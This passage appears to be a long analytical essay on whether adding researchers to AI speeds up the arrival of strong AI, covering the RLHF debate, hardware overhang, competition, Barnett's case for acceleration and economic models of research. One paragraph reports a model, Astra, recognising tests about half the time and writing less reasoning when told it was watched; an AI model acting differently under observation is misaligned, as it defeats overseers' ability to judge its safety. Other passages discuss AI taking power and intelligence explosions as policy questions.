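Critics also reply that even a recruit who stays in safety can speed up AI. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed the method for language models so that AI would do what people want. OpenAI then used it to turn language models into products, including ChatGPT.

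Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never expected the method to be enough, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and because a capable AI might behave well until it could do irreversible harm. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on those problems without first building the simple version and seeing how it fails. More ambitious proposals also use the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

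Christiano saw three reasons to think the acceleration did little harm. RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Other people would have developed it before long. And if nobody had, the public would have kept underestimating what AI could do, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt. Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which agrees with Christiano's estimate that the work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

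Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good the models already were.

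Their disagreement narrowed once they compared totals. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring strong AI forward by one or two weeks. He also guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the new money was perhaps three to five times as dangerous as ordinary AI investment because more of it aimed directly at strong AI. Using Christiano's conversion, that would bring strong AI forward by 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more drastically, which an estimate in weeks would not capture.

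They never settled how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been released without RLHF and behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. That is some evidence for Habryka's side, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

Another reader argued to Christiano that RLHF either made no difference, because others would soon have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently matters even when others would eventually have done it, and that a bad side effect has to be weighed against the good. If someone else would have done a recruit's work anyway, both its benefit and its harm shrink, so it would be odd to discount only one.

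In a separate discussion, Christiano answered the general complaint about "capability externalities", the ways safety research makes AI more capable as a side effect. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about these side effects at all, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. A safety researcher would then speed up the field less than a third as much as a capabilities researcher. If one safety researcher's good work makes up for ten capabilities researchers, that side effect hardly matters. It decides the question only if the safety work itself achieves almost nothing, or if a particular result turns out to be as commercially important as Habryka thinks RLHF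 was.

Another researcher replied that safety people should still aim for the smallest possible side effects, because competition and wishful thinking will lead them to excuse too much. They listed topics that improve safety without making models more capable in general, such as detecting hidden malicious behaviour in a model. Christiano thought few useful topics meet that standard, since unreliable AI is hard to sell and anything that makes it reliable makes it more valuable. Christiano's own rule was to score a project by its safety progress minus *X* times its acceleration, where *X* is a trade-off rate. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration then beats a project with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration whenever *X* is below 9. Soares would presumably set *X* much higher.

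Later writers have mostly accepted that the side effects exist. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, advances in safety and alignment almost always bring strong AI closer. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next one faster, and an AI that answers truthfully will also answer people building something dangerous. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd agreed that "all safety work is capabilities work" and was "50-50" on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. Kidd thought somebody else would soon have invented it, and that safety research only really got going after ChatGPT, partly because some experiments need capable models. For instance, researchers could not run an interesting test of debate until models were good enough to argue.

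Expert 8 noticed that a real gain in safety can do harm, apart from any effect on speed, if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company releases a model only when it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. If safety researchers cut a new model's risk from 20% to 4%, the company releases it, and the world faces a 4% risk instead of none. But if a careless rival would have released a similar model at 20% anyway, the same research would cut the risk by 16 percentage points. So the value of a safety recruit depends partly on whether companies would hold back dangerous models, and the case for recruiting is stronger when companies are more careless.

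*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers deliberately speeding up the AI abilities that would help with alignment research. It concedes that success would probably speed up AI in general, that even vague details of a technique can be enough for others to copy it, and that the policy could hurt any safety plan that mainly needs time. Because this acceleration is deliberate, Christiano's small percentages for side effects don't apply to it.

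Christiano thought that where safety people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely through deliberate acts, above all OpenAI's training of GPT-3. One of Bergal's readers argued that if the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably done strong net harm so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement that worries about catastrophic risk. Without that movement, Bergal argued, the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them and little extra time. Bergal also expects future recruitment to speed up AI much less than past recruitment did, because so much money and talent now comes into AI from people with no interest in safety. That is a good argument about an ordinary entrant in 2026, but it is less reassuring about the rare entrant who might found the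 next frontier company.

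## The case that faster AI development is not harmful

Some people think that *r*, the risk added by each day that strong AI arrives earlier, is zero or negative. People who debate whether altruistic recruits make up for the speed-up usually assume it is positive. If *r* is zero or negative, even a researcher who joins for the salary and never thinks about safety does no harm by speeding up the field. People who hold this view can still accept that an earlier arrival gives safety researchers less time, as long as they think its advantages outweigh that loss.

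### Hardware overhang

Strong AI needs good methods and enough computing power to use them. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every six months, and somebody discovers the method when there is just enough to run one strong AI. If the discovery comes *m* months later instead, there is enough for

2<sup>*m*/6</sup>

of them, which is 4 after one year and 64 after three. The world would go from no strong AI to 64 almost at once, or the owners could use the spare hardware to train something much more capable. One opponent of a pause thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because they leave developers too little time to check what a system is doing. In this example, a researcher who brings the discovery forward by a day makes the waiting stock about 0.4% smaller.

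The argument assumes that AI progress is limited by methods rather than chips. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes nearly the opposite, since new methods come from experiments that need computing power. If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. In this model, the expected slowdown in computing power growth delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The model doesn't include the effect of extra researchers, so under its assumptions recruiting them would neither bring strong AI forward nor shrink the stock.

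The model also assumes there will be no software explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a good chance that limited computing power wouldn't slow such an explosion until its late stages. If so, the amount of hardware available at the start matters a lot, and people who expect a software explosion have the most reason to want the methods early.

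But the stock grows because companies buy chips, and they buy chips because AI earns money or looks likely to. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes several ways in which progress in AI leads to more progress. Better systems bring in revenue and investment, attract talented staff and speed up research. If researchers make AI more useful, they also make hardware more worth buying. Suppose extra researchers bring the discovery forward from month 36 to month 30, but the excitement shortens the stock's doubling time from six months to five. The waiting stock is 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 either way, and it arrives half a year earlier.

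*Against “argument from overhang risk”* applies the same reasoning to a pause on large training runs. A pause would cut spending on chip design, chip production and research, and fewer people would enter the field, so all of these would be behind where they would otherwise have been when it ended. The pause would shorten the time safety researchers have with powerful models only if companies then caught up within months, since that time might be only a couple of years even without a pause.

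OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that OpenAI was not trying to keep its stock of hardware small. It is also a clear example of AI progress leading to more chips.

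According to the overhang argument, AI would jump ahead after a pause because hardware would have kept improving in the meantime. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Companies would also keep buying chips to run the models they already have. These are good reasons to expect some overhang after a pause. They give less support to the claim about new researchers, because if computing power is the limit, an extra researcher hardly changes when strong AI arrives.

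A shortage of recruits also differs from a pause because it has no end date on which everyone rushes to make up for lost progress. AI Impacts explains that a limit on training leads to a jump only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and companies can then catch up. A fast catch-up is not always worse, either. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that it can lower the risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level, but can raise it if the danger grows more than proportionally with speed.

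The book's website has an objection that applies even when the stock of hardware is small. The first strong AI might need a large share of the world's hardware and still be clever enough to find much more efficient methods, after which the same hardware could run a thousand faster systems. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. Training a system can also take far more hardware than running it, and that hardware can run copies once training ends. If the objection is right, an early arrival delays the jump only by however long the AI takes to improve itself.

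Expert 6, one of the eleven people who answered 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument about money. Spending more on large models now could mean slower growth in spending around the time of strong AI, because spending would have less room to increase. Suppose investors would never put more than $1 trillion a year into training. When strong AI comes within reach, spending could still grow a hundredfold if it were $10 billion a year, but could only double if it were already $500 billion. Slower growth would give the world longer with systems just short of strong AI, which would draw attention to alignment and give institutions time to adapt.

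Expert 6 thinks this benefit is limited because spending more on training usually involves work on whatever stands between today's systems and strong AI, and because the alignment community is growing partly for other reasons. Expert 6 still thinks publishing such work probably does net harm. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to doubt the benefit. Investors unsure of their returns will tend to spend in steps, and larger projects take longer to build, so a large gap between actual and possible spending might not close suddenly anyway.

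The case was stronger in 2017. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, still earned more from video games than from data centres, so hardware was improving largely for reasons unrelated to AI. Computing power was also scarcer, and a researcher who sped up progress on AI methods could hope that strong AI would arrive before it became abundant. Computing power is now abundant, and AI pays for most of its growth. An extra researcher today may still slightly reduce the eventual jump in AI capabilities, but could just as well increase it by making chips more profitable.

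### More rivals

Delay also gives other companies and countries time to catch up. Expert 4 sees this as an advantage of earlier strong AI, since fewer of them would be building it at the critical time. Having fewer developers matters because one careless rival can lead the others to lower their standards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI said in its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If each frontier company had an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one was careless would be 27% with three companies and 47% with six.

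Expert 4 lists five other considerations. Two are the skills and influence that people who care about the danger can gain in a capabilities job, whatever its effect on the pace of AI. The other three are about timing. If strong AI arrives earlier, there is less time for work on alignment and governance and for careful people to rise to senior positions. There is also less time for world politics to change, which could be good or bad. Expert 4 judges the two sides about equal, which is a weaker claim than saying faster AI is harmless, though it implies an *r* closer to zero than Expert 3 would give.

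But progress attracts rivals, just as it increases chip sales. Habryka thinks ChatGPT attracted them. Followers also learn from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes a follower six months behind and finds that it would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, because it would have fewer new ideas to copy as the gap closed. A researcher who publishes a breakthrough therefore speeds up rivals too.

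The competition argument can still hold if new rivals need years to build data centres and hire staff, and strong AI arrives before they are ready. But it no longer supports adding every new researcher, because one who joins the leading company and keeps its results secret may add to its lead, rather than increasing competition as a researcher at the fifth-placed company would.

Recent arguments about competition in AI usually concern China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disagrees on national security grounds, assuming that a slower pace is safer. The United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart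 could do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down, spend more on safety and still match China's pace.

Parrack adds that a research lead is worth little if China can steal it, and that slowing down would give American companies time to protect their secrets. Recklessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The reasoning is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power and the United States can't. But if the American advantage is mainly in chips, the country has little need for a few more machine learning graduates to stay ahead.

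Like the hardware argument, the competition argument favoured extra researchers more in 2017 than it does now. Anthropic did not exist then, and a much faster field might have reached strong AI with fewer companies involved. A researcher who starts now can only help the companies already competing to reach it before more join.

### Learning from capable systems

Many people think safety research goes better with a capable AI to study, and Kidd gives debate as an example. Expert 6 says researchers may need capable models to observe whether a system has learned goals of its own, though people disagree about how long before strong AI this becomes possible. A good enough model could also do some of the alignment research itself. But Expert 6 notes that a lot of alignment research, including theory and the study of models' internal workings, doesn't depend much on having more capable models.

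Whether this favours speed depends on what gets faster. Safety researchers have good material to work with from the date of the first models worth studying until the date of strong AI. If faster progress brings both dates forward by a year, they get no more of that time, and they lose a year of the slower work that came before. They gain time with good material only if the first date moves forward by more than the second. Expert 3's objection about problems that take a fixed number of years makes the lost year matter more, because some of the slow work could have started without a capable model.

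Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Anthropic was building models throughout the years when Amodei says a slowdown would have been pointless, so this account suits the company. But the reasoning is sound regardless, and each new capabilities researcher now shortens the period that safety researchers were waiting for.

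A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2017 would have finished around 2022 and could have done some good by bringing forward the models that people now study. Someone who starts today will finish well after *t*<sub>1</sub>. People who accept the argument from capable systems should therefore welcome fewer capabilities recruits than they did in 2017, unless they think today's models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from.

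Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040, with a chance of around 20% that AI will overtake every human expert before 2029. On that forecast, researchers may have many years to study better models. Waiting may also let more capable systems teach the public and governments about the stakes, as the episode's subtitle suggests ("If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake").

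*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubts that any of this learning would be enough. It argues that developers grow AI systems by training them, that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what they want, and that building more such systems as early as possible doesn't supply that knowledge. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that this learning helps only if lessons from models too weak to be dangerous carry over to models that are dangerous, which people dispute.

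Some evidence suggests that stronger models are harder to study. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proves little. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Supporters of the argument could answer that researchers would never have found these problems without a model capable enough to have them. A more capable model lets researchers find new problems but makes their old tests less reliable, and they need time with it to develop better ones.

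### Barnett's case for people alive today

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues for acceleration without relying on hardware or rivals. The argument has four premises:

1. Faster AI development will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, and it will raise living standards everywhere.
2. A violent AI takeover is possible but unlikely, and pausing AI wouldn't make it meaningfully less likely.
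3. Hardly anyone can tell which actions today will make the world better in millions of years, so long-term arguments for delay are weak and uncertain.
4. The interests of people alive today deserve substantial weight of their own.

Barnett concludes that accelerating AI is morally acceptable because the clear benefits to people alive today outweigh the doubtful case for delay. Barnett sees reasonable arguments on both sides of whether acceleration is better for the long-term future, and doesn't claim that it is.

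The second premise applies only to a peaceful transfer of power. Barnett objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people handed power to them gradually through legal and economic processes. Commenters answered that a lawful AI takeover could still be ruinous, because AIs might buy up farmland for other uses, or outcompete people fairly until AIs owned even the rights to water. Barnett expects enough wealth for everyone to live on welfare, charity, family support, investments or jobs in which customers prefer a human. One critic replied that people would by then have lost their bargaining power, since the economy would no longer need their work. Barnett's answer therefore depends on governments and AI owners remaining generous towards people they no longer need.

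Opponents can reject the conclusion without caring about the far future. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also on the book's website, accepts that people whom AI could have saved would die during a delay, but argues that superintelligence built recklessly would kill them too. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so if strong AI would end all of these deaths at once, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive. Counting only lives saved and lost among people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Soares's example, a lost year could add 3 percentage points to the chance of failure, which is well above that threshold.

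Counting prosperity as a further benefit of speed would raise this threshold. Two other considerations would lower it: many of those who die each year are old and would lose fewer years than a child would in a catastrophe, and strong AI wouldn't cure everything immediately. Barnett would mainly dispute how much a delay reduces the risk, because under the second premise a pause adds almost no safety. So the argument depends less on the uncertainty of the far future than it seems to. If a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points, concern for people alive today would favour delay as well.

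Delay may also do less harm than Barnett supposes. 80,000 Hours notes that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use the present ones, which alone could transform science and medicine. A reader of *The costs of caution* similarly suggested that being careful with language models need not slow down medical AI, robotics or self-driving cars, but admitted an exception, since a language model might automate medical research. This exception is large, because an AI that could do the research itself is the most likely source of the billions of saved lives in Barnett's first premise. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and feels the urgency after losing a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later, but still wants a slower pace.

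Some economists also defend faster development. *AI acceleration*, an issue of the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a paper that finds concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster technological development, combined with good safety measures. It also describes a more cautious result by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich. The main exception is an AI that helps people live longer, so Barnett's case is stronger when it rests on medicine than on growth.

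Mechanize has also defended its work in *The future of AI is already written*, which argues that developers can't steer away from full automation. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Even if full automation were inevitable, people might still affect when it arrives. But if they couldn't, new researchers would bring none of the early cures that Barnett wants.

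Other defenders of acceleration compare a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, but they allow that a person who merely declines to help does no such harm. Their comparison therefore gives a career adviser no duty to recommend machine learning. Barnett's case does give a reason to recommend it now, however much computing power there is, because people are still dying of diseases that AI might cure. But Barnett thinks acceleration is acceptable only "as long as it’s paired with adequate safety measures", so it matters whether new researchers care enough to take those measures.

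## How much one more researcher speeds up AI development

An average new researcher probably adds less than one person's share of the field's progress, because newcomers partly repeat what others are doing and the easy ideas run out. Economists include both effects in their models of research. With a few guesses added, those models can be used to estimate *a*, how much sooner one new researcher makes strong AI arrive.

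### A model of research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and two colleagues measured how much harder it gets to make progress as the easy ideas run out. Computer chips kept doubling in density, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Jones had already built this pattern into a model of economic growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, uses a similar model for AI software. In simplified form it is

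growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *S*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *S* is how good the software is, *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below one because people working side by side duplicate effort. With *λ* = 0.4, twice as many researchers make progress 1.32 times as fast. The exponent *β* is above zero because better software is harder to improve. The full model also has a term for the computing power that researchers use in experiments. Newcomers have to share it, which lowers *λ* further.

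Suppose that a field has *N* equally good researchers. One more raises the research effort by 1/*N*, which speeds up the search for better methods by about *λ*/*N*. Better methods account for only a share *s* of AI progress, because companies also use more computing power each year, so AI as a whole speeds up by *s* × *λ*/*N*. If strong AI would otherwise arrive in *T* years, the extra researcher brings it forward by about

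*s* × *λ* × *T* / *N*

years. For illustration, take *s* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.4 and *T* = 5. If 100,000 people contribute to progress, one more brings strong AI forward by about 5 minutes. If only 5,000 researchers at frontier companies matter, one more of them brings it forward by about 1.75 hours, but then somebody who joins a small firm or a university department has no effect at all.

The formula assumes the entrant works for the whole period. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate when strong AI is five years away will contribute only student projects before it arrives. The formula also holds *N* fixed, but each researcher's share shrinks every year in a growing field.

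The formula also leaves out *β*. One extra researcher can't keep widening the software's lead over where it would have been, because each improvement makes the next one harder. In the model, 1% more research effort eventually makes the software about *λ*/*β* percent better than it would have been, and the lead stops growing at that point. Forethought's middle estimate for that ratio is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate allows for the AIs doing the research becoming smarter over time, so it may be too high for human researchers. AI's effective computing power, which counts both better software and more chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, the field makes a 1.2% improvement in about two days. One researcher in 5,000 adds a fiftieth of 1% to research effort, which brings strong AI at most about 55 minutes sooner, however far away it is.

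The figure could be higher if the entrant's results also speed up other researchers' work. Christiano attributed a speedup of roughly four days to early work on RLHF and language models. By the formula, about 55 average frontier researchers would need five years to produce the same speedup. A small group that develops an important method early can have a much larger effect than its share of the headcount suggests, and the formula cannot be used to identify such a group in advance.

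### Computing power as a bottleneck

Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, giving a company 900 times its present research labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would limit the speedup, and one said that experiments were already queuing for computing power.

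The geometric mean of the answers was that AI progress would be 5 times as fast. If half of AI progress comes from software, software would improve roughly 10 times as fast, and since 900<sup>0.34</sup> is about 10, *λ* is about 0.34. When the interviewers asked about separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments, the combined answers implied a larger effect, with a *λ* of nearly 0.5. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

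For *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, forecasters asked researchers the opposite question. The researchers said that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress 40% more slowly. If a company hired ten times as many people and bought no more chips, each would have a tenth of the computing power and work at 60% of the old pace, so together they would do six times as much. This implies a *λ* of 0.78, before any allowance for duplicated work. That is hard to reconcile with the interviews in which computing power is the main limit. The reason may well be that people find it easier to imagine working around a shortage of chips than using 900 times the labour.

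Estimates from 2026 fall between these two. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two inputs equal weight. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Another researcher, writing for METR (2026) in July, guessed that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which also gives an exponent of 0.55.

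| Estimate | *λ* | One more researcher among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought interviews, overall speed | 0.34 | 1.5 hours |
| Cotra | 0.5 | 2.2 hours |
| Tadepalli; METR researcher's guess | 0.55 | 2.4 hours |
| *AI 2027* interviews, no duplication | 0.78 | 3.4 hours |

The last column uses *s* = 0.5 and *T* = 5, as before, and leaves out *β*. The answers differ by a factor of about two, much less than the twentyfold difference between counting 100,000 contributors and counting 5,000.

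For recruits, the true exponent is probably towards the low end or below it. Most of these estimates concern people who think faster or get more done, which avoids the coordination that extra colleagues require. The two 2026 models also assume that extra labour can always make up for scarce chips at the same rate (an elasticity of substitution of one). If researchers are waiting for computing power, a newcomer mostly makes the wait longer, and *λ* is close to zero.

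The interviews suggest that an added researcher's effect depends on the work. One researcher said that small experiments take more coding time than computing time, and another that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use) needs talent more than chips. But some methods work only at large scale. RLHF, for instance, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it worked on GPT-3. Since the interviews, in March 2024, AI has greatly reduced the time researchers spend coding, so adding an ordinary programmer now helps less, while large experiments still need chips.

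### The best researchers and the typical one

Individual researchers can differ greatly from the average. The *AI 2027* forecasters also asked how much top researchers matter. On one reading of the answers, a company staffed entirely by top researchers would make progress 2.5 times as fast as a real company and 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers.

These differences in the whole company's speed imply much larger differences between people, because of the exponent. With *λ* = 0.4, a company needs about ten times as many researchers to go 2.5 times as fast, so one top researcher does the work of about ten average ones and nearly a hundred median ones. The median researcher does about a tenth as much as the average, because a few people pull the average up. In the example with 5,000 frontier researchers, the top researcher brings strong AI forward by about 17 hours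 and the median one by about 11 minutes.

A higher *λ* would shrink the gap between researchers, and the survey answers are guesses about companies that don't exist. Still, one of Forethought's interviewees thought that a few exceptional experiments account for most progress, which would make a wide gap unsurprising. Anthropic has better evidence in its own attribution of progress to specific staff members, which it has not published. METR saw this data in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

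The number of people a programme sends into capabilities research is a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI. A programme with 200 median graduates speeds up AI about as much as one that produces two top researchers. The same is probably true of safety research, though nobody has asked the equivalent question about it.

### Jobs that somebody else would take

If a company hires a new researcher who is 10% better than the runner-up it would otherwise have hired, strong AI arrives only about 10 minutes sooner, which is 10% of the 1.75 hours for a whole additional researcher.

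Replacement is rarely all or nothing, because the runner-up may take another job in AI, and the person who loses that job may take another. What matters is how many people work in the field once everyone has settled. Economists would answer with supply and demand. Suppose that companies hire *d*% more researchers when pay falls by 1%, and that *e*% more people want to be researchers when pay rises by 1%. One extra person in the labour market lowers pay slightly, which lets companies hire a little more and drives a few people away. The field grows by

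*d* / (*d* + *e*)

of a researcher. If *d* is 1 and *e* is 3, as might be true of beginners, whom universities can train in large numbers, the field gains a quarter of a researcher. If *e* is 0.2, because hardly anyone else could do the work at any price, it gains 0.83. I have made up these values, but they show why the replacement argument is strong for ordinary recruits and weak for rare ones.

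Pay suggests that the best researchers are hard to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company probably wouldn't offer that much if the next applicant could do the job. However, hiring a researcher from a rival doesn't add anyone to the field, and part of the money may be for knowledge of the rival's methods.

Hiring is harder to interpret. Anthropic has grown too quickly to have a fixed number of posts, so hiring one applicant doesn't necessarily keep another out. But a company can only grow that fast if plenty of suitable people apply. The low acceptance rate at MATS suggests that safety research also has plenty of beginners, so each one does less good there too, because someone else could take their place.

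### The 400-hour project

One forum user tried to work out the harm done by a single small project, a machine learning engineer's tool to automate part of coding. The user estimated that a typical 400-hour project shortens the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours for every hour of work. Shared among 8 billion people, 17 years is less than a tenth of a second each.

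The amount of work, 400 hours or about a fifth of a working year, is the least doubtful input, and how much that work would speed up AI is much more doubtful. The forum user assumed that the project would speed up AI as much as an average one. A commenter replied that the main danger comes from moving the frontier forward, which the main AI companies mostly do, and that average capabilities work might even slow things down by distracting people. The commenter asked whether researchers at the big companies would use this project's tool, or something inspired by it, to automate their own work. The forum user accepted that the average might be a poor guide to this case. If the frontier is what matters, an engineer who works on a side project instead of joining a frontier company might even be doing good.

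The arrival formula implies that average work does far more harm than the forum user's estimate of 17 years of life lost. In a field of 100,000, a fifth of a year of average work brings strong AI forward by about 13 seconds. If each year of acceleration adds 3 percentage points to the risk, as it could in Soares's example, those 13 seconds cause 96 deaths on average. With 40 years left per person, that is almost 4,000 years of life, over 200 times the forum user's figure. For the loss to be only 17 years, the project would have to bring strong AI forward by about a twentieth of a second, which may well be right for a side project that no frontier company ever uses.

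The forum user also relied on other people's comments for the claim that earlier AI is dangerous, and didn't argue for it. Another critic said the reasoning would condemn every improvement in computing, since people have used computers to help design better ones for decades. The forum user replied that persuading the engineer was outside the scope of the post. That is fair, but it means the 17 years is an answer only for someone who already accepts the danger.

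A third objection was that the estimate counted only harms, which would make anything look bad. The forum user couldn't think of a benefit of similar size from a coding tool. One possible benefit is that strong AI would arrive sooner. If it ended all deaths, arriving 13 seconds early would save about 24 lives, compared with the 96 in the calculation above. The forum user later noticed that the estimate left this benefit out. If nobody can do anything to make strong AI safer, delay doesn't lower the risk, and speeding it up seems good for the people who would enjoy its benefits for longer.

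### When AI speeds up the researchers

Companies can now add research labour by using AI systems as well as by hiring people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Progress on Anthropic's own combined index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

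METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree may have helped to start the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This fits Anthropic's headcount, which has grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024, within the range Kidd gave for frontier companies. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

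The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, a few research findings can speed up several companies at once, an effect the arrival formula leaves out.

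Some of the public evidence supports a smaller speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by treating Anthropic's model Mythos as a one-off jump from a much larger training run. 80,000 Hours replies that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

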